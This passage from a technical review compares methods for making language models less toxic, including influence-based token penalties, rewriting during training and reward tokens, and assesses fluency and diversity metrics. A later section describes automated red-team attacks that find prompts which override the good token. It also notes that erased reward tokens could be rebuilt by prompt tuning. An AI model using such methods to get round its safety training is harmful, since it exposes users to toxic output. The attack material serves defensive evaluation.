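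### Penalising chosen tokens

Labelling methods need either a token in front of the prompt or a special search when the model generates text. Two newer methods try to make the model safer without either. One of them, *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), looks for the training tokens that most encourage toxic output and penalises the model for predicting them.

They find these tokens with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if it trained slightly more on a given piece of text. For the $j$-th token of document $i$, the score is

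$$S_{ij}=-(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x_{ij})$$

Here $L(x_{ij})$ is the loss on that token and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Training a little more on the token moves the weights by a small amount in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$. The two $\bar g$ terms are the average gradients of the log probability of toxic and non-toxic continuations. A high score therefore means that the token makes toxic continuations more likely relative to harmless ones. (Coalson and colleagues drop the minus sign partway through their derivation, but a high score has this meaning only with it.)

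They select tokens in the top 1% of scores, along with the token on either side, up to a limit of 2% of the corpus. If $T_i$ is the set of chosen tokens in document $i$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})$$

with $\lambda=1$. The second sum resembles unlikelihood training but behaves differently once a token has become rare. When a token's probability is 1%, unlikelihood training pushes its raw score down with a strength of 0.01, and this loss does so with a strength of 0.99. The penalty has no lower limit, so the push never fades.

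The experiments used models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, which trained four times on a billion tokens of web text. These results are for a model with 1 billion parameters, scored with Detoxify. Reward-augmented decoding uses a separate reward model to adjust token probabilities during generation.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity on web text |
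|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.8% | 33.5% | 18.74 |
| Filtering by toxicity | 51.3% | 20.1% | 18.58 |
| DPO | 69.2% | 17.4% | 19.14 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 25.4% | 2.2% | – |
| IF-Guide | 10.1% | 2.9% | 22.22 |

IF-Guide reduces toxicity much more than filtering does and works especially well on toxic prompts, but it predicts ordinary web text worse, with a perplexity 19% higher than that of ordinary training. Coalson and colleagues attribute the increase to the small amount of training data and expect it to shrink in larger runs, which they lacked the resources to test.

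Training finished models further with the same loss achieved most of the gain, reducing toxicity probability by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3 and raising perplexity by at most 0.5%. About 400 million tokens, a tenth of what the from-scratch models trained on, were enough for a substantial reduction. Late training worked much better here than in the experiments by Korbak and colleagues, perhaps because this loss directly lowers the probability of toxic tokens. The models they trained late only learned to associate such tokens with a label.

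Coalson and colleagues also say that their models lack an internal representation of toxicity, but one of their own tests makes this doubtful. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations for toxic and non-toxic prompts, then added or subtracted multiples of it during generation. Subtracting enough of it raised average maximum toxicity and toxicity probability to 1.0. The model could still produce toxic text, so the training appears to have suppressed the behaviour without erasing it.

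Finding the tokens takes a lot of computation. Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model would take about 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Using a much smaller model and faster arithmetic reduces this to 7.5 hours and works nearly as well. At that rate, scoring a corpus of 600 billion tokens would still take 4,500 hours. Coalson and colleagues didn't compare their method with control tokens, so choosing between them means relying on results from different models, prompts and classifiers.

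### Rewriting and judging the text during training

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label with a stronger model that supervises pretraining. The method splits each document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens. The stronger model can rewrite those tokens to make them safer, but the beginning stays unchanged, even if it is unsafe. The model being trained also writes its own continuations. A judge scores the candidates for safety and quality, and the model is trained with DPO to prefer the best one to the worst.

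Keeping the unsafe beginning trains the model on transitions from bad text to good. Filtering out whole documents removes these transitions, and labelling sentences provides them only where a clean sentence happens to follow a toxic one in the corpus.

Tan and colleagues continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on web text chosen for its unsafe content. Their method raised the model's average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1 (higher is better), while ordinary training on text from the same corpus lowered it to 75.5. A judge model rated the new model's continuations of unsafe text better than the original model's in 77.7% of comparisons. Average benchmark accuracy rose from 47.6% to 49.1%.

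This supervision takes far more computation than labelling. In the best version, the model wrote 16 continuations for every passage. Including the original text, the judge has 136 pairs to compare on quality, in addition to the separate safety ratings. Labelling the same passage takes one run of a small classifier per sentence.

When Tan and colleagues trained the model from scratch, they used only one continuation per passage. The win rates compare the text with that of the original, fully pretrained Llama model.

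| What the model learns from | Safety score | Win rate, ordinary beginnings | Win rate, unsafe beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.2 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten text | 96.7 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| The better of the original and the rewritten text | 96.4 | 5.3% | 25.8% |
| The better of the rewritten text and the model's own | 97.5 | 32.4% | 12.1% |

Rewriting accounts for 11.5 of the 12.3 points gained in safety, while the judge mainly improves quality. A developer who cares only about safety might therefore rewrite the unsafe passages once, before training, and do without the judge.

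The safety scores need to be read with caution because poor writing can still be safe. The model trained from scratch on original text scored 85.2 on safety, compared with 76.9 for the original Llama model, but the judge preferred its writing in very few comparisons. In another experiment, a model trained on its own unjudged continuations eventually produced strings of words and symbols that were completely safe but meaningless.

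## What is lost in fluency and diversity

A model can get a perfect toxicity score by writing badly, for example by continuing every prompt with "and it was a lovely day". Most studies of toxicity therefore also report output perplexity as a stand-in for fluency, and dist-n as a measure of diversity.

### Output perplexity

To compute output perplexity, a larger language model reads the generated text and gives each token a probability. For a continuation $y$ of $T$ tokens after a prompt $x$, with $q$ for the larger model's probabilities,

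$$\text{perplexity}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) set up the test that Lu and colleagues later followed. They generated continuations of up to 20 tokens and measured the text's perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. If every token had a probability of 1 in 12, the perplexity would be 12.

Lower perplexity counts as better because a larger model assigns low probability to ungrammatical text. But it assigns very high probability to repetition. Suppose a continuation starts with five ordinary tokens that each have a probability of 5%, then repeats a phrase whose tokens each have a probability of 95%. After 15 repeated tokens, its perplexity is 2.2, while 20 ordinary tokens would have a perplexity of 20. Bland text also has low perplexity, since stock phrases are easy to predict.

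Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested how well perplexity tracks fluency in newer models. They used prompts, light fine-tuning and changes to internal activations to make Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models write about a chosen topic. A 32-billion-parameter language model then rated the text's fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was 0.

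The examples show errors in both directions. A model steered towards carrots kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is very predictable. A fine-tuned model asked to describe a sound wrote "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is fluent but improbable. The judge's fluency ratings agreed fairly well with human ones (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), so errors in its ratings probably don't explain the missing correlation.

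### Dist-n

Dist-n is the number of distinct n-token sequences divided by the length of the text. When computed within each continuation, it does not measure whether a model writes the same text every time. Suppose a model writes the same 20-token sentence, with no repeated pair of tokens, in all 25 continuations of a prompt. Dist-2 is 19/20, or 0.95, within each continuation, the highest possible value for 20 tokens, but 19/500, or about 0.04, over all 25 together.

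Liu and colleagues count distinct n-grams over the 25 continuations of each prompt and then average over prompts, so their measure would detect a model that repeats the same text across a prompt's continuations. It would miss a model that used the same 25 stock sentences after every prompt, or one that kept making the same point in different words. Nonsense can also score well. In their comparison, GeDi had the highest dist-1, 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-2, but also the highest perplexity, 60.03.

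The maximum dist-n score depends on n and the length of the text. A 20-token continuation has 19 pairs of adjacent tokens but only 18 triples, so dist-2 can't exceed 0.95 and dist-3 can't exceed 0.90. That is why GPT-2 can score 0.85 on both, even though triples repeat less often than pairs. Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured 0.787 for dist-2 and 0.948 for dist-3 on GPT-2 large with continuations of 1,000 tokens, where both limits are close to 1.

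### Quark's scores

Lu and colleagues report these figures for the models they trained to reduce toxicity:

| Model | Perplexity, RealToxicityPrompts | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Perplexity, WritingPrompts | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 11.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 12.99 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 15.49 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Quark | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 14.49 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

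Quark raised perplexity by 10% on RealToxicityPrompts and 12% on the story prompts, while PPO raised it by 26% and 19%. Quark's model also repeats pairs of tokens slightly more often, though its repetition of triples barely changed. If every continuation has 20 tokens, the fall in dist-2 from 0.85 to 0.80 means 400 distinct pairs instead of 425 across the 25 continuations of a prompt, and the number of distinct triples fell from 425 to 420.

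GPT-2 lost more fluency when Lu and colleagues trained it to change the sentiment of its text than when they trained it to reduce toxicity. Perplexity rose from 11.42 to 14.54 for positive text and 14.72 for negative text, an increase of 27% to 29%. They describe the trained model as equal to the original in fluency and diversity, which seems generous. The larger increase makes sense, since part of the test was to continue a negative prompt positively or a positive prompt negatively. Most continuations of a harmless prompt are already clean, so toxicity training has less to change.

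Human raters didn't notice a loss of fluency. On RealToxicityPrompts, they found Quark's text more fluent than GPT-2's in 26% of pairs and less fluent in 19%. With 200 pairs, that would be 52 to 38, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated Quark more fluent than PPO in 28% of pairs and less fluent in 18%. But the raters compared single continuations, so they couldn't see whether a model's continuations were similar to one another.

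### Two perplexities for the same GPT-2

In one table, Weng and colleagues report a perplexity of 25.57 for unmodified GPT-2 large and 12.47 for Quark. They strike out Quark's figure and note that such values often indicate unnatural repetition. By these figures, Quark halved GPT-2's perplexity, which contradicts Lu and colleagues' finding that Quark raised it by a tenth.

They copied the 12.47 from the Quark paper but seem to have measured GPT-2 themselves. Their figure for GPT-2, 25.57, is close to the 25.45 that Liu and colleagues reported for GPT-2 large in 2021.

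The 11.31 is harder to explain, because Lu and colleagues say they took their baselines other than PPO from that 2021 study. For PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and DAPT, every figure on RealToxicityPrompts matches. GPT-2's toxicity and diversity scores match too, and only its perplexity is different. The same thing happened in the sentiment tests, where Liu and colleagues have 29.28 for GPT-2 and the Quark paper has 11.42. (It also lists DExperts at 25.83 in one of those tests instead of 45.83, which looks like a misprint.)

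Lu and colleagues probably remeasured GPT-2's perplexity with the program they used for Quark and PPO, and left the other baselines as they were. If so, their program must compute perplexity differently from the one used in 2021. A misprint is unlikely to have produced both 11.31 in one test and 11.42 in another.

The papers may average perplexity differently. Liu and colleagues report the mean perplexity of the continuations, which a few strange texts can raise considerably. If nine continuations have a perplexity of 10 and one has 150, the mean is 24. Averaging the log probabilities and then converting the result to perplexity gives 13. That difference is about as large as the gap between the papers, but they don't say whether averaging is the cause.

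Perplexity also depends on the length of the text, so a score means little without the settings used to measure it. Yidou-Weng and colleagues list GPT-2 large's perplexity as 25.57 on short continuations and 13.74 on continuations of 1,000 tokens. Lu and colleagues say they followed the 2021 setup, which used short continuations, so length probably isn't the reason here.

One can still compare each method with a GPT-2 score that was probably measured in the same way:

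| Method | Source of the perplexity | Perplexity | GPT-2 in the same source | Change | Dist-2 (GPT-2's in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | Lu and colleagues | 12.47 | 11.31 | +10% | 0.80 (0.85) |
| PPO | Lu and colleagues | 14.27 | 11.31 | +26% | 0.80 (0.85) |
| DAPT | Liu and colleagues | 31.21 | 25.45 | +23% | 0.84 (0.85) |
| DExperts | Liu and colleagues | 32.41 | 25.45 | +27% | 0.84 (0.85) |
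| PPLM | Liu and colleagues | 32.58 | 25.45 | +28% | 0.86 (0.85) |
| GeDi | Liu and colleagues | 60.03 | 25.45 | +136% | 0.84 (0.85) |
| DPO | Weng and colleagues | 21.59 | 25.57 | −16% | 0.76 (0.87) |
| TRACE | Weng and colleagues | 27.51 | 25.57 | +8% | 0.87 (0.87) |
| TRACE, stronger setting | Weng and colleagues | 29.83 | 25.57 | +17% | 0.85 (0.87) |
| LTLA | Yidou-Weng and colleagues | 29.81 | 25.57 | +17% | 0.85 (0.87) |

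Perplexities can be compared when they come from the same source. Quark's text has a lower perplexity than PPO's, and DAPT's has a lower one than GeDi's. Quark's apparent lead over DExperts, 12.47 to 32.41, is unreliable because the two figures come from different sources. Human raters found a much smaller difference, judging Quark more fluent in 26% of pairs and DExperts in 21%. The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the methods either, because there is no fixed rate for converting between the two ways of measuring, which differ by a factor of 2.25 in the toxicity test and 2.56 in the positive sentiment test.

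The same mixture may affect the results on story prompts. The Quark paper reports a perplexity of 12.99 for GPT-2 and 38.11 for DAPT on these prompts. DAPT's figure is almost three times GPT-2's, although it was only 23% higher in the 2021 test.

The evidence that Quark's text is repetitive is weak. Weng and colleagues strike out the perplexity of some methods, including DPO and Quark, because of "extremely low n-gram diversity". That description fits DPO, which has a dist-2 of 0.76 and a dist-3 of 0.78. But Quark, with 0.80 and 0.84, is about as diverse as MuCoLa, with 0.82 and 0.83, whose perplexity they don't strike out.

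The researchers have better evidence for DPO because they ran it themselves and also measured the entropy of its continuations, which shows how widely the model spreads its probability over different texts. Entropy fell from 52.06 for GPT-2 to 39.52 after DPO. If these figures use natural logarithms and each continuation has 20 tokens, GPT-2 was choosing among the equivalent of 13.5 equally likely tokens at each position, and the DPO model among about 7. That is a drop of nearly half, while dist-2 fell by only 13%. Quark's small fall in dist-2 could hide a similar loss, and measuring the released model's entropy would show whether it does.

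A model can lose diversity and still write fluently. On Gemma-2B, DPO lowered perplexity from 15.75 to 14.39 and dist-2, a measure of diversity, from 0.86 to 0.74, but a GPT-4 judge rated the DPO model's text slightly more fluent than the original model's (3.94 against 3.76). The low perplexity seems to come from safe, likely wording rather than repetition.

### How the settings move the trade-off

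Lu and colleagues measured the effect of Quark's main settings on their validation prompts. Raising the weight of the KL penalty lowered perplexity and slightly raised toxicity. Sorting the data pool into more quantiles lowered toxicity and raised perplexity. With ten quantiles instead of five, the token for the best quantile appears in a tenth of the training examples, about 102,000 over the whole run instead of 205,000, so the model has less text from which to learn how to write after that token.

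The type of KL penalty made a smaller difference, with perplexity ranging from 12.72 for the exact penalty to 13.86 for the approximate one. The approximate penalty may have had no real effect, in which case chance alone moves perplexity by about 0.6. Quark's increase over GPT-2 on the test prompts was 1.16, only about twice that.

The penalty hardly changed the diversity of Quark's text. Dist-2 was 0.79 with the exact penalty, 0.80 with the approximate one and 0.79 with none, so something else must keep the text varied. A large effect would be surprising with such a small penalty weight.

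### Why the worse samples protect diversity

Including text from the lower-reward groups in training seems most likely to limit the loss of fluency and diversity. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the highest-reward group, still placing its reward token before each text, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.194 to 0.115. But the output became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 12.72 to 21.92, and less diverse, with dist-2 falling from 0.79 to 0.43 and dist-3 from 0.83 to 0.66. They suspect that the model overfit to the texts in that group.

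Training repeatedly on a small group of high-scoring texts may reduce diversity. If the pool starts with one continuation for each of the 85,000 training prompts, the best fifth has 17,000 texts. The model makes 500 updates with 128 texts each before it samples again, for a total of 64,000 examples. That is less than one use per text on average if the examples are spread over the whole pool, but nearly four if they all come from the best fifth. The model then writes new text that resembles those 17,000 continuations. Much of it scores well and enters the best group, and the next round trains on it.

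Training on the lower groups interrupts this process. All the reward tokens share the same network, and a continuation with one insult still has perhaps 19 other tokens of ordinary English. Training on it under a low-reward token keeps the grammar and vocabulary in use without teaching the model to write insults after the high-reward token. The lower groups also contain most of the continuations of hostile prompts, so without them the model gets little training in continuing such prompts.

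Perplexity rose to 21.92 while diversity fell, which suggests that the model was reusing the same phrases after prompts where they didn't fit. If the text had become repetitive within each continuation, it would have been easier for GPT-2 XL to predict, and perplexity should have been lower. The model probably wasn't copying whole sentences, because that would have reduced distinct word pairs and triples by about the same proportion. About 45% of the possible pairs were distinct, compared with 73% of the possible triples, so the model seems to have been combining the same short phrases in new ways.

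The run that used the best group without a reward token doesn't fit this account. It lost much less fluency and diversity, with a perplexity of 14.19 and a dist-3 of 0.77, though it also ended up unexpectedly more toxic. I would still keep the lower groups, since training on them takes no extra work once the scorer has scored the text, but it is uncertain how much diversity they preserve.

### What labelled pretraining costs

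Korbak and colleagues pretrained their models from scratch, so they had no original model to compare with. They measured the distance from GPT-3 instead. They drew 4,096 samples of at most 64 tokens from GPT-3 and computed

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{GPT-3}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model under test. They used the same samples for every model, so the top half of the fraction never changes. The ranking depends only on how probable each model finds GPT-3's text.

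This is the reverse of output perplexity, which depends on the probability a larger model assigns to the tested model's text. Suppose GPT-3 writes four kinds of sentence 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a collapsed model writes the first kind 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. When GPT-3 scores the output, the collapsed model has a perplexity of 2.6 over the four kinds, and a perfect copy of GPT-3 has 3.6. The collapsed model therefore looks better on perplexity, even though its KL from GPT-3 is 1.5 and the perfect copy's is zero.

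Korbak and colleagues note that KL divergence from GPT-3 favours models trained in the ordinary way, because GPT-3 sometimes writes toxic text. A model that has stopped writing such text moves away from GPT-3 even if it has lost nothing useful. On toxicity, labelling still stayed closer to GPT-3 than any other method that used the scores. Filtering moved furthest from GPT-3 in the tests on personal data and code style.

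To measure variety, they generated 2,048 samples from each model. Token entropy, computed over all the samples, falls when a model uses a narrower vocabulary. The share of distinct tokens within an average sample falls when a text repeats itself. They show most of these results as charts, and the table shows whether each is higher or lower than with ordinary training.

| Method | Token entropy across samples | Distinct tokens within a sample | LAMBADA accuracy (toxicity models) | HumanEval |
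|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Lower | Close to ordinary training | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Filtering | Somewhat lower | Fairly close | Lower | Lower, but equal with 100 attempts |
| Unlikelihood | About the same | Slightly lower | Very low | Lowest |
| Weighting by reward or advantage | About the same | Slightly lower | Lower | As good as labels or better, but below ordinary training |

Labels and filtering made the samples more alike but did not make individual samples repeat themselves. One would expect this from a model that imitates only the safest 5% of sentences or the cleanest 25% of documents, because these cover fewer subjects and styles than the whole corpus. Quark also lost a little variety across continuations, with no clear sign of repetition within them. Unlikelihood training didn't narrow the vocabulary, but the text repeated itself slightly more, which this version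 of the loss did nothing to prevent. Korbak and colleagues found no severe collapse with any of the methods.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The model trained with labels scored slightly higher on it than the ordinary model in both the toxicity and personal data experiments. Unlikelihood training matched the ordinary model in the personal data experiment but did very badly in the toxicity experiment, probably because its loss also penalised common words.

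GLUE is a set of text classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each task separately, three times per task. The model trained with labels again scored closest to the ordinary model, ahead of filtering in the toxicity experiments and unlikelihood training in the personal data experiments. GLUE doesn't require the model to write anything, so it can show that the model still represents language well, but not that its text is still varied.

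HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, is the exception. Its score is the share of problems for which at least one of 10 or 100 attempts passes the tests. All five methods fell further behind ordinary training on HumanEval than on the language tests, and only filtering matched ordinary training at 100 attempts. Training on labels did no better than filtering or the two weighting methods.

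A loss of variety could be part of the reason, since a hundred attempts help less when they resemble each other. The label also marked lines that follow Python's style guide, which has no bearing on whether a program works, so the good token may have led the model to write tidier code that was less often correct. The published diversity results don't cover the code models, so it isn't possible to tell which effect mattered more.

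These models were small, but training on reward labels didn't lower benchmark scores in Nvidia's much larger model either. Those scores are weaker evidence about variety, because they usually depend on a single answer to each question.

### Measurements that would reveal a hidden cost

The share of distinct words in a text, averaged over texts, is a much simpler measure than perplexity, but Macocco and colleagues found that it tracked rated fluency better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. It worked because the worst texts in their experiment repeated the target word over and over. They doubt it would be sensitive enough for methods that do subtler damage, and random words would get a perfect score.

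The toxicity results don't carry over directly to reward labels. Activation steering reduced toxic output more than prompting or fine-tuning did, but the fine-tuning was very light, with 455 examples and 30 updates, and the comparison didn't include control tokens. The fluency correlations also come from writing about a topic. The measures work for any method, though, and most need only a small model and a few thousand generated texts.

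A developer who wants to know what a reward label has cost could make these checks, always with the good token in place:

- **Perplexity against the original model.** Score both models' text with the same program, at the same length and on the same prompts, and report the median as well as the mean. A large fall deserves as much attention as a rise.
- **Distinct words and pairs.** Count distinct words within each text to find loops, and distinct pairs over all 25 continuations of a prompt to find stock phrases.
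- **Similarity of meaning.** Convert the continuations to vectors with a sentence-embedding model and average the cosine similarity between them. Doing this across different prompts as well would catch a model that gives the same answer to everything.
- **Entropy of the continuations.** In the DPO experiment, this showed a much larger loss than dist-2 did.
- **Loss on clean human text.** An increase means that the model has become worse at predicting harmless writing. Separate figures for dialects and subjects would show who bears the cost.
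- **One attempt and many.** Compare the share of problems solved in one attempt with the share solved in 100. If only the second falls, the model has probably lost variety and kept its ability.

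## How the method fails and how to notice

### Toxic text without the good token

All of those measurements were made with the good token present. Without it, most of the improvement disappears, as it did in Nvidia's experiment. Training on labels mainly teaches the model when to write toxic text, so it hardly reduces such text overall.

Korbak and colleagues chose their 1% of unlabelled sentences at random, so a text that starts without a token should resemble ordinary web text. If the software also fails to block the control tokens, the model will usually write one itself. About 99% of sentences had a token and about 95% of those tokens were bad, so a model that reproduced the token frequencies in its data would start with the bad token about 94% of the time. This would do limited harm, because the bad token marks nearly all the text, and sentences after it are therefore at most about 5%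 more likely to be toxic than the average sentence. What a Quark model writes without a reward token is less predictable, because Quark updates the model only on inputs that begin with one.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken the token's effect. If the new data contain no control tokens, training still changes the weights the token acts through, but no example reinforces the token's meaning. A developer can put the good token before the clean examples in the new data. A developer can also generate text with the good token and fine-tune the model on that text without the token, so that clean text becomes the default. Neither precaution removes the behaviour learned under the bad token.

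You can detect the problem by running the same prompts with the good token, with the bad token and with no token, and repeating the test after each later stage of training. If the good and bad tokens start to give similar scores, the model is losing the distinction between them. If the score is low only with the good token, any program that leaves the token out will get the old behaviour.

Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before release. This would stop a casual user from using those tokens, but in GPT-2 large, erasing four of them removes only 5,120 numbers and leaves the 774 million weights that produced toxic text in response to them. Lu and colleagues compare their reward tokens to prompt tuning, in which a developer freezes a model and trains only a few input vectors. Anyone who has the weights could probably use prompt tuning to train a substitute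 for an erased token.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the good label itself and remove control tokens from users' text, but removing labels isn't practical when they are ordinary words. ALT replaces Quark's tokens with phrases, so a user can type "very toxic" before the prompt, and the company can't filter out every phrase that has a similar effect.

"Unlearning" is therefore a misleading name for what reward labels do. Even methods designed to remove an ability often only hide it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of a subject towards a random vector. They then fine-tuned models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as one trained on unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model pretrained without medical tokens needed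 13 times as much of this text as the RMU model. A model trained on reward labels should be even easier to restore, since it never lost the ability.

### Hostile prompts can outweigh the token

A prompt also influences what kind of text the model writes, and it can work against the token. Korbak and colleagues tested this with automated attacks, in which a second language model wrote prompts intended to provoke bad output. They scored each prompt by the average score of 512 responses, showed the second model some of the more successful prompts and asked it to write more. They ran ten separate attacks on each model, each lasting ten rounds.

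The table shows the score of the worst prompt found. For toxicity, the score is the average probability that a response is toxic. For the other tasks, it is the number of faults per character.

| Task | Ordinary training | Labels | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 | – |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 | – |

The labels reduced toxicity a great deal, but the labelled model's score of 0.16 with a prompt is still about 145 times its score without one. If the classifier's probabilities are right, about one response in six is toxic, and an attacker who draws 25 responses has a 99% chance of getting at least one that is toxic.

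Under attack, the token reduced toxicity more than a simple calculation would suggest. Without a prompt, labelling divided the odds of toxic text by about 13. The same reduction in odds would lower an attack prompt's score from 0.96 on the ordinary model to only 0.65 on the labelled one. But the attacks searched for prompts separately on each model, so the search may have found a weaker prompt for the labelled model.

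In the other two tasks, the worst prompt for the labelled model scored higher than the worst prompt for the ordinary one. The code result is hard to interpret because Korbak and colleagues scored the prompt together with the response, so the score includes faults in the attacker's own code. That problem doesn't explain the result on personal data. Averaged over all the attack prompts, the labelled model leaked much less personal data than the ordinary one, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss a serious weakness. Developers should report the score for the worst prompt as well as the mean.

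For every method that used the scorer in pretraining, scores also kept rising from round to round and had not clearly leveled off after ten. The results therefore show only how much an attacker can achieve in a short attack. The attacker in this test only had to send prompts and score the responses, without access to the weights.

Adding the labels late made the model easier to attack. In the personal data test, a model trained with labels only late reached the same score after one round of attack as a model trained with labels throughout pretraining did after ten.

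Korbak and colleagues put the good token before the hostile prompt, which may have made the attacks easier. In the training data, the good token rarely comes directly before a toxic sentence, so the model had little training on this combination. Putting the token between the prompt and the response would match the data better, since clean sentences sometimes follow toxic ones. But this would work only after a complete sentence, and the attack prompts for toxicity were meant to be incomplete.

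Unlikelihood training probably resisted the attacks so well because it lowers the probability of toxic words directly and doesn't rely on a token that the prompt can outweigh. Its advantage also appeared on a fixed set of difficult prompts, so it wasn't specific to the search. But unlikelihood training also reduced general ability and was the least robust method on personal data.

Screening the output is a more practical remedy. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none did, they kept the lowest-scoring one. For toxic prompts, this lowered the toxicity probability from 87% to 31% for their ordinary model, and from 41% to 8% for the model trained on their most heavily filtered corpus. They didn't test control tokens, but a developer could add the screen to any model because it needs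 only finished text.

### High scores are partly luck

A high score can come from a good text or from a lucky error by the scorer. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the same problem in agents that learn which actions led to a high total reward, or return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive a guarantee under three conditions:

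- **Coverage.** From every starting point, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded attempts earned the return that the user will ask for.
- **Near determinism.** The same action in the same situation has the same result, except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** After each step, the software subtracts the reward just earned from the return it asks for.

If an attempt has $H$ steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, then

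$$\text{return asked for}-\text{average return achieved}\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

When outcomes are deterministic, $\epsilon$ is zero and the agent gets the reward the user asks for. Otherwise the agent can do very badly. Suppose one action always earns 0.9, and a gamble earns 1 with 10% probability and nothing otherwise. Only the gamble ever earns 1, so an agent asked for 1 always gambles and averages 0.1. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a similar example and shows that even infinite data wouldn't help.

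Asking for less solves that case, but not all others. Suppose action A succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while action B succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. In 100 attempts, each action accounts for 9 successes. An agent asked for success therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, although always choosing A would succeed 90% of the time.

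Text generation avoids most of this if the whole continuation counts as one action, as it does in Quark. With only one step, consistency is automatic. A fixed classifier always gives the same text the same score, so the text fully determines the score. That may not hold if the scorer is a language model that samples its verdict.

The coverage condition is harder to satisfy. The best group holds a fifth of Quark's pool, but it may hold almost none of the continuations of a hostile prompt. If the judge gives an unexpected score 1% of the time, the bound is 0.07 when a fifth of a prompt's continuations are in the best group and 1.02 when only 1% are, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

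Conditioning on several scores at once makes coverage worse, because fewer training texts match each combination of labels. If three unrelated scores are each split into five equal groups, only one text in 125 would be in the best group for all three. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to condition on a target for each of several returns.

Length has a similar effect. If each sentence has a one-in-five chance of meeting a standard, independently of the others, only about one ten-sentence text in ten million meets it throughout. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task where, for a similar reason, the number of recorded attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of each attempt. Labelling each sentence separately avoids the problem because a good example then has to be only one sentence long.

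### A small example of scorer noise

A deterministic score can still be wrong about the text. Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations of a prompt. Of these, 900 are polite and score 0.90, where 1 is clean. The other 100 are insults. The scorer gives 90 of them 0.30 but misreads the other 10 and gives them 0.98. The result depends on how many groups the developer uses:

| Number of groups | Texts in the best group | Insults among them | Share of insults |
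|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Insults made up 10% of the original text. They make up 5% of the best group when the text is split into five groups, 10% with ten groups, and 100% with a hundred. The effect would be weaker in practice because real polite texts vary in score, and some would score above 0.98. Still, narrowing the best group doesn't necessarily reduce its share of insults. Lu and colleagues found that using more groups lowered toxicity, but they measured toxicity with Perspective, which had also supplied the reward, so they couldn't detect insults that Perspective wrongly scored as polite.

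Rescoring the top group with an independent scorer shows how much of its high score came from scoring error. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, the group's true quality is only half as far above average as its first scores suggest, and the second scores will fall to match. Sorting by the average of four independent scorers raises that proportion to 80%. Running one fixed classifier four times doesn't help, because it makes the same errors each time.

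### Why Quark has to sample again

Labels can only select from existing text, so a token for a score that no training text reached has no examples to learn from. Even the best token can make rare text only a limited number of times more common. If the best group is a fifth of the pool, that limit is five times, so text that GPT-2 writes once in 10,000 continuations can become no more common than one in 2,000 after the first sorting.

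Repeated sampling and sorting removes this limit. If each round achieved the full fivefold increase, the same text would make up 31% of the output after five rounds. Older texts stay in the pool and slow this growth, but fresh samples still made a large difference in Quark's ablation.

Without fresh samples, labelling has little theoretical advantage over training only on the best text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that the two methods need similar amounts of data. Their bound on the error from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples. Collecting better text is therefore more attractive than collecting much more text of the same quality.

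### When the model learns the scorer's mistakes

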